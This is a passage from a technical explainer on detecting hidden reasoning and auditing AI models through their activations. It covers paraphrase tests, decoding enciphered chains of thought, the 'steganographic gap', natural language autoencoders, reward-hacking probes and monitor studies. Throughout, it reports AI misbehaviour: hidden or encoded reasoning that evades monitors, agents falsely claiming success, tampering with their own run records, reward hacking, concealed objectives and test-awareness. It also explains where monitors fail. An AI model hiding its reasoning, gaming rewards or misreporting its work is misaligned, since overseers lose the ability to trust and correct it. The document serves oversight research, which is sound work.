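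A mismatch between a concept and the word it fires on is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs contain hidden reasoning, and that the detector fires on an unrelated word in 90% of those runs and in 30% of the harmless ones. It then flags 90 runs with hidden reasoning and 29,970 without, so a flagged run has a 0.3% chance of containing hidden reasoning. If the detector fired on an unrelated word in only 1% of harmless runs, that chance would still be only about 8%. The share of runs with hidden reasoning could also be much lower than 100 in 100,000, because nobody had seen steganographic reasoning in a production model when Schulz and colleagues wrote their paper.

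### Tests that separate the explanations

To learn more, the overseer can make three changes and observe the result. They can remove the concept from the activation at "folders" and see whether the agent's report changes by more than it does for random directions. They can reword the whole chain of thought up to that point, keeping its meaning, and let the agent continue from there. And they can replace the party email with a neutral one while keeping the agent's own words fixed. In the simplest cases, the explanations make these predictions:

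| Why the concept fired on "folders" | Concept removed there | Chain of thought reworded | Party email replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context from the email, which the agent doesn't use | Same report | Still fires, same report | Stops firing |
| Context from the email, which the agent uses | Different report | Still fires, same report | Stops firing |
| Unwritten planning | Different report | Still fires, same report | Still fires |
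| Content hidden in the wording | Different report | Stops firing, different report | Still fires |
| A detector that responds to the word | Same report | Stops firing, same report | Still fires |

No single column is enough. Removing the concept can change the report even when the cause is ordinary context mixing, since removing sentiment at commas also changed a model's answers. Rewording separates hidden wording from unwritten planning, but only if the overseer predicts the result beforehand. Otherwise, they could take the concept's survival as proof of a deep plan, or its disappearance as proof of a code.

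Testing for hidden reasoning by paraphrasing it can also miss hidden content or wrongly flag an honest model. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that some hidden content survives paraphrase, and that a paraphraser can change an honest model's answer by dropping a legitimate step. They make the same criticism of a test used at Anthropic, which trains one copy of a base model on original reasoning and another on paraphrases, then compares their performance. A gap might mean only that the paraphrases were harder to learn from. If there is no gap, the copy trained on the originals may have failed to learn the code.

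The third comparison is with harmless text, which the overseer can get by running the same agent on the same mailbox with a working mail service, so that the agent has nothing to conceal. If the concealment concept fires on unrelated words in 30 of 100 of these runs and in 33 of 100 runs with the exhausted quota, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two sets of transcripts should be about the same length.

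### Which written steps change the answer

The same kind of editing can show which sentences in a chain of thought matter. The overseer changes one sentence, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there several times, because its output varies by chance. In an invented example, the agent claims success in nine of ten continuations of the original text. Changing the sentence about folders leaves the count at nine, but changing a sentence about the quota lowers it to two. The sentence about the quota is therefore the better place to look for the cause of the false claim, regardless of where the concealment concept fired.

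Schulz and colleagues used a version of this test on models that had learned to keep a hidden running calculation in their text. They corrupted one value and checked what the model wrote next. Beyond the first three or four steps, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others produced values that fitted neither the correct sequence nor the corrupted one. This is good evidence that the models were computing with the text. However, corrupted text is also unlike what they normally write, which could itself have caused the errors.

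Some models did recover the correct value in the first few steps, evidently by working it out from the question without reading their own text. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore weak evidence about a short piece of reasoning, since the model may have both written the step down and computed it internally. The test is more informative for a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before. The paraphrase test can also fail to expose a short hidden calculation, because the model repeats the calculation.

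### Decoding a chain of thought from activations

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, to write its chain of thought in a simple letter-substitution cipher while still answering in English. They then tried to recover the reasoning without using any knowledge of the cipher.

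The test used 50 questions that each required two intermediate facts. One asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its enciphered reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, so there was reasoning to decode.

The main tool was the logit lens, which takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step for predicting a word. The result shows which word the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The decoding worked as follows:

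1. Apply the logit lens at every token of the chain of thought, and drop repeated words.
2. Have a small language model turn the resulting fragments into a readable paragraph.
3. Have a larger language model score, from 0 to 10, how closely the paragraph matches the true reasoning.

The English translation of the word the model was writing was most probable around layer 58. Transcripts from that layer scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only the words to which the logit lens assigned high probability improved them further. Averaging over neighbouring layers hardly helped. Fang and Marks describe the best reconstructions as substantially accurate. For a question about the birthplace of the US president in 1905, the filtered fragments included "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany" in roughly the right order.

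The scores for the finished paragraphs probably overstate what the activations showed. The questions are about famous people, so a language model given "president", "1905" and "capital" could supply Roosevelt and Albany from its own knowledge. The fragments are better evidence because they contained these names before the small model edited them.

Fang and Marks also tested a method closer to a concept map. For each person or state, they took the model's activation after reading the name in plain English and subtracted its activations for random words to get a direction. They then measured how closely that direction matched the activation at each token of the enciphered reasoning. The match was strongest where the reasoning mentioned that person or state, and it differed most from a random control around layer 20. A detector built from plain English can therefore locate a concept in text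 the overseer can't read, at least in this model. This layer was far from the best one for the logit lens, so an overseer should choose a layer for each method separately.

This was an easy case in several ways. The fine-tuning changed relatively little of the model and used translations of the original model's reasoning, so the model may have continued to think in English and enciphered the words only at the end. Fang and Marks expect that a code that emerged during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, could be more complex and correspond less closely to English. The cipher also looked like gibberish, so anyone reading it would have known to investigate. Even when decoding works, recovering a word doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

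### Comparing two readers

If the text looks innocent, the overseer first needs some sign that it contains hidden information. The classical approach is to compare it statistically with text known to be harmless. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for a chain of thought, because collecting harmless examples requires already knowing which ones hide something. They also note that normal reasoning differs a lot between models.

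They propose measuring how useful the text is to two readers. The receiver is a model that may be able to decode the hidden content, often the model that wrote it. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. In plain terms, the steganographic gap is

gap = (receiver's score with the text − receiver's score without it) − (sentinel's score with the text − sentinel's score without it).

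Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the sentinel's from 40% to 50%. The gains are 50 and 10 points, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives 0.8, which means the sentinel missed four fifths of the receiver's gain. Anwar and colleagues define a text as steganographic for that task if the gap is positive.

The test used models that had learned to use code words while tracking a series of coin flips. For the model with the larger set of code words, the divided gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of them, 0.29 when it had learned half, and near zero when both readers were the same model. In another pairing, the sentinel also lacked only two code words, but the gap was 0.70, so the number of missing words doesn't predict how much a sentinel can decode.

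The choice of sentinel can also distort the result. A weaker sentinel may gain more than the receiver from ordinary reasoning because it needs more help, which makes the gap negative. Giving the sentinel more time to reason can shrink a real gap, because the sentinel starts to break the code. The gap also depends on the task. When Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words of some solutions but left the numbers readable, the gap was near zero for finding the answer and large for detecting remarks that the model was being tested.

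The measure is designed to detect only hidden reasoning, so it can miss reliance on the wrong evidence, as one of the experiments shows. A model learned to summarise loan applications in a warmer or colder tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality, and to base its decision on the summary. The summaries raised the model's accuracy at predicting the biased decisions by 11 points and the untrained sentinel's by about twice as much, bringing both to 88%. The gap was therefore negative, even though the decisions relied on nationality, which should have had no influence. Anyone could read the tone, so by this definition the model wasn't hiding anything, but it would fail a check that it relied on the right evidence.

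A positive gap doesn't prove disguise either, because openly encoded reasoning produces one, and private shorthand that a model picked up in training might too. The method also requires that the overseer can replay the text safely and that the text's effects appear during the test, so it would miss a hidden instruction that matters only next month.

The gap is a single figure for a whole set of texts, but an overseer could narrow down the location by rewording one sentence at a time and seeing which change reduces the receiver's advantage most. Testing every sentence of a long chain of thought would take many runs, so a concept map is useful for choosing which sentences to test first. If the concealment concept fires on "folders" and rewording that sentence removes most of the gap, the two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

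### Reasoning that never reaches the page

All these tests assume that the model needs the text being tested. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that readable reasoning might be fragile, partly because further reinforcement learning could make models drift away from legible text. By late 2026, there was good evidence that models also had less need to write out their reasoning.

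In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on tests it ran on models before their release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems this way if they would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes or less.

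A separate estimate puts the length of task that GPT-6 Astra completes half the time without written reasoning at between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 sets of problems, but the model solved at least 98% of the problems in ten of them, so those ten gave little information about its limits. The estimate for the short-answer problems fell from 150 minutes to 19 when the testers added ten imaginary sets of very long problems and assumed the model would always fail them. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.5 on some of the real problems, with accuracy on one test of abstract visual puzzles rising from 28% to 92%.

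In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes. They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Since lower perplexity is a main aim of the first stage of training, the trend is likely to continue. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

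Models are also getting better at controlling what they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that this was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at following instructions to leave out specified content, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't measure how often models leave out content without being told to.

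Written reasoning is still useful. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own runs, and that their reasoning remained open in those cases. AISI expects monitoring to work best when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Schulz and colleagues describe a safety argument based on the need for long reasoning: if a task is too long for a model to do internally, and no trace of it appears in the chain of thought, the model probably isn't doing it. As models become able to do more without writing, that argument covers fewer tasks.

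This trend makes reading activations more valuable, but concepts will also fire more often on words that don't mention them, in harmless runs as well as harmful ones. A mismatch will therefore be even weaker evidence of a code. For each new model, the overseer has to measure again how often mismatches occur in harmless runs. The steganographic gap can't detect unwritten reasoning, because a text that the model doesn't need gives the receiver no advantage.

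Location also becomes less informative if a model answers immediately, because all its work then happens at the tokens of the question, and several steps may happen at the final question mark. The layer where each concept appears may then be more informative than the token where it fires. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. In such a model, the overseer would also have to record which repetition the concept appeared in.

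Fang and Marks could check their decoding against the true text, but unwritten reasoning has no text to check against. The overseer can instead use questions with known intermediate steps. For the question about the first American woman in space, a detector for California should fire before the model answers Sacramento. If the question is about the first person to walk on the moon, a detector for Ohio should fire instead. The overseer can then replace the California component with the Ohio one in the first run. If the answer changes from Sacramento to Columbus, the detector has found an unwritten step that the model used.

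## What the readings have done for auditors and monitors

A California detector helps only someone who already suspects that the concept of California is active in the model. An auditor investigating odd behaviour in a real model often doesn't know which concept to look for, so recent work has tried to turn activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which Anthropic used when auditing Claude Opus 4.6.

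### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under audit. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take the activation at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model, and scale it to length 1.
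2. Insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it without seeing the transcript.
3. Give the reconstructor only this description and have it produce an activation.
4. Reward the verbalizer for a close match with the original, and adjust the reconstructor to make the match closer.

If *z* is the original activation, *ẑ* the reconstruction and *z̄* the average activation, the quality of the match is

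1 − (average of ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖²) / (average of ‖*z* − *z̄*‖²).

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't reward a description for being true or readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. That keeps the descriptions readable, but it may carry over Opus 4.5's assumptions about how models think. The descriptions don't seem to rely on a private code, since paraphrasing them, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

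### "Russian" before "vodka"

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one of these transcripts, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the user's mention of vodka, which looks like the obvious cause. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

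They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model used it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't naming languages at random.

The early mentions suggested a cause outside the transcript. If some training examples paired an English translation of a foreign message with a reply still in the original language, a model trained on them would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found such training data. This is good evidence for the method, because the readings led to a checkable prediction about something outside the model. Removing those examples and retraining would test more directly whether they caused the switching.

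In another case, the position of a reading affected how the auditors interpreted it. A user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions at the token where the model gave its answer referred to deception, but those at earlier tokens didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how sparse autoencoder features affect one another and the output. The graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

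Auditors can also use the descriptions to test whether the model relies on what they describe. The auditor edits a description, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In one example, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. When they added the difference strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the edit worked only about half the time and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

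A second edit is more convincing because it didn't contain the new answer. The model was told in its system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of a single token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

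### Which claims to believe

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims against the input, and found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

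The researchers ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more often true. Repetition across ten tokens is weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations, because neighbouring activations share much of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all. Relying on repetition also makes the reading less precise about location, since a claim that is credible because it recurs over ten tokens can't be tied to a single token.

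The reconstructor provides another check, because deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Both checks used claims about the input text, which an auditor can verify by reading it, but nobody can directly check whether a model suspected a trick, and the verbalizer might infer more than the activation contains.

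Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether readings of a model's suspicion that it was being tested changed when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the description of any token referred to a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 real evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate of flagged transcripts.

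Sampling can also miss the relevant tokens. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the readings showed less suspicion of being tested than the model had written down. The written remarks took up a small part of a long response, and even the tokens next to them had descriptions with no mention of a test. If 1% of the tokens carry a suspicion, a random sample of 50 will miss them all about 60% of the time. A missing mention is therefore weak evidence that a concept was absent, which is a reason to give the attribution graph more weight than the absence of "deception" before the answer 491.

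Reading every token is rarely practical. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this infeasible for much longer transcripts.

### An auditor with a hidden objective to find

In a harder test, an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the auditor and used the tool to try to find out what was wrong with a model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. The auditor succeeded if it established that the target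 knew it was exploiting such errors.

Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The descriptions that revealed this idea appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had begun its answer. An overseer who inspected only the word "chocolate" could have missed them.

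The setting favoured the autoencoder in some ways. Earlier research on this kind of model had already found a relevant feature near the middle layer, so the researchers trained the autoencoder there. Results from a later layer's autoencoders referred to particular habits but not to reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued. When the agent could search the documents that described the preferences, but not the later training data, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

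Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using the model's own neurons, a simpler tool that needs no extra training. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

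### A better description or a better location

Averaging a model's activations over each turn of a conversation makes a long transcript easier to summarise, but loses where in the turn a feature fired. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these averages. With about 128 active features per activation, a 351-token turn gives roughly 45,000 feature activations to inspect if the autoencoder is applied to each token, but only about 128 if it is applied to the average.

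Averaging over a turn can also bring out properties of the whole turn. In one example, an assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95. The strongest features from single tokens concerned digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged feature represented incorrect answers to such puzzles. Der and colleagues suggest that details such as the current word vary from token to token and largely cancel out, while a topic or a style persists. They picked this example by hand to show the contrast.

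The overall comparison is less one-sided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick out a turn from ten candidates using only a list of its features, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. It then judged which list described the turn more completely. Anthropic reports these results:

| Features | Picked the right turn | Preferred as a description |
|---|---|---|
| From single tokens | 95% | 23% |
| From the average of the turn | 74% | 77% |

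Features from single tokens identify a turn well because they often contain its exact words, and an overseer needs these features to find where something happened. The preferences came from an AI judge, so they don't show that a human auditor would reach better conclusions from the averaged features.

Each kind of autoencoder works best on the kind of activation it was trained on. Der and colleagues measured the squared error of each reconstruction as a share of the activation's squared length, so outputting all zeros would give an error of 1. An autoencoder trained on averages had an error of 0.097 on averages and 1.799 on single tokens. One trained on single tokens had an error of 0.355 on averages and 0.162 on tokens. A combined version, in which half of the features must rebuild the average and all of them must rebuild each token, came close to the better of the two on each, with errors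 of 0.116 and 0.167. It also recovered the feature for wrong puzzle answers, but missed some other properties that the autoencoder trained only on averages had found. An overseer could use averaged features to choose a suspicious turn, then use single-token features to look for the relevant words in it.

### Monitors in production and on sale

By December 2026, some of these methods had moved from audits to routine monitoring. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and people understand little about how well they work or where they fail.

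Compute limits determine much of the design. Anthropic's investigation of recent security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each had 2,000 tokens, describing every token with a natural language autoencoder would take about 480 trillion tokens of text. Google's work on Gemini showed that a probe can score every token with far less compute, so it makes sense to select transcripts with a probe and use slower tools on those.

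Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by stealing the answer key. The company found signs of it in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three common tests of agents. These rates may be high partly because Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory.

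Researchers at Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial coding examples. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and an independent test would be stronger evidence.

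Goodfire looked for ordinary web texts that strongly activate the direction, to show what it represents. One described computers that manufacturers had designed to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These texts support the label, since they have little in common except gaming a measure. They also show that the direction responds to descriptions of cheating by others. A monitor built on it might therefore flag an agent that honestly reports a loophole in its tests, just as a deception detector might fire on emails about a fraud trial. The overseer should measure false alarms on such reports before relying on the monitor.

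### Whether explanations help people decide

A map or description is useful to a human overseer only if it improves their decisions. Earlier work gave little reason for confidence that it would. The 2022 study of unsuspected shortcuts found that saliency maps made people only somewhat more doubtful of a bad model. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites another study, in which people labelled pictures with a model's help. Those who could choose which part of the picture the model should focus on were right 72.68% of the time, against 73.57% for those who just saw its predictions. People often agreed with the model whether or not it was right.

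Furby and colleagues ran two experiments with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then calculate the answer from those concepts alone. In the first, 12 clinicians with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten pictures. All saw the model's concepts and could adjust them, and half also saw saliency maps. The group with maps got 81.7% of diagnoses right and the other group 75.0%, a difference of four diagnoses in 60 that could easily be due to chance.

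The model was right on 70% of these pictures. Clinicians agreed with its diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they left the concepts alone, and with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they adjusted them. Furby and colleagues conclude that adjusting the concepts helped clinicians trust the model about as much as was warranted. However, clinicians chose when to adjust the concepts, and they probably did so more often when a diagnosis already looked doubtful.

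In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Some had an accurate model, and others had one that misread certain cards. The table shows how often players chose the best move. Without advice, they did so 74.4% of the time.

| What players saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
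| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing concepts such as the value of their hand helped players with both models, but the evidence is modest because the result only just passed a one-sided significance test and was one of many comparisons. Adding saliency maps and letting players adjust the concepts didn't clearly help further. With the accurate model, players who had these additions chose the best move about 83% of the time, less often than those who saw only the concepts.

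Several other recent studies found that explanations raised trust or confidence more than accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 study of visual puzzles, 27 people answered before seeing the AI's prediction, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose with the prediction and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only with the explanation. The study may understate what an explanation can do by itself, because the explanation always came after the prediction, which had already given people most of the help available.

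*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions shown with a written explanation. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy barely changed. Natural language autoencoders could mislead auditors in the same way, because their output is also fluent text that may be false in its details.

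Explanations can raise experts' trust in an AI too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people who score sleep recordings for brief awakenings to rate their trust in different methods. Their average rating was 8.4 for their own scoring, 7.3 for an AI without explanations and 8.8 for one with them. One wrote that the explanations "were the confirmation for me". The paper calls this a strong sign of misplaced trust, but the ratings can't establish that without a comparison of the people's and the AI's accuracy.

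Most of these experiments measured whether people reached the right answer or how much they trusted the AI. A reviewer checking whether a model relied on the right evidence has a different task, because they may have to reject the model's reason even when its answer is correct. An experiment on this task should include correct answers that rest on a shortcut, such as a horse that the model recognised from a copyright tag in the photo.

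Two recent studies have designs worth borrowing. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), annotators record a diagnosis and their confidence, then see the AI's prediction and a heatmap on the X-ray before making a final decision. This separates the annotator's initial judgment from the AI's influence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives each participant four correct and four incorrect AI answers, so it can test trust in wrong answers as often as trust in right ones. In one condition, participants see reasons why an answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong. Conflicting explanations can also be useful, since *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports from earlier research that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. An overseer could therefore show reviewers two heatmaps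 made by different methods, instead of only the more persuasive one.

### Whether they help an AI monitor

When there are millions of transcripts to check, another model will often read the concept maps. The agent that found the hidden objective is encouraging, but it could question the target model and choose which tokens to inspect, while a monitor that receives a finished transcript with a few highlighted passages has a narrower task.

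*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies a related task, in which an AI monitor receives either a transcript or an autoencoder's description and must pick the one account of the conversation that the transcript supports. If the monitor does badly, the description could lack the necessary information, or the monitor could be failing to use it. To distinguish these, the researchers added the invented word "zorblax" to the evidence and to the correct account. The monitor then reached an AUROC of 0.976 with descriptions and 0.990 with transcripts, so it uses the text it receives. This check doesn't show whether the descriptions help it catch misconduct.

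In one setting of *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), an AI monitor that reports misbehaviour must also quote the passage that supports the accusation. An overseer could compare that passage with the places where a concept fired in the audited model. If the monitor quotes the agent's claim that it deleted 40 emails and the concept also fired there, that claim is a good place for a person to start reading. If the passages differ, the overseer can edit each one separately and see which edit changes the agent's behaviour.

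To test whether highlights help, an overseer could give a monitor the same transcripts without highlights, with highlights where the concept fired, and with the same number of highlights placed at random. The random version matters because any highlight may suggest that something is wrong and lead the monitor to accuse more agents, including innocent ones. The comparison should therefore hold the false positive rate fixed, at 1% for example, and measure how many more guilty runs the monitor catches with the real highlights. A fourth version could highlight the sources of the concept instead of the tokens where it fired, since removing the sources did far more to correct models' answers in the experiment with false statements.
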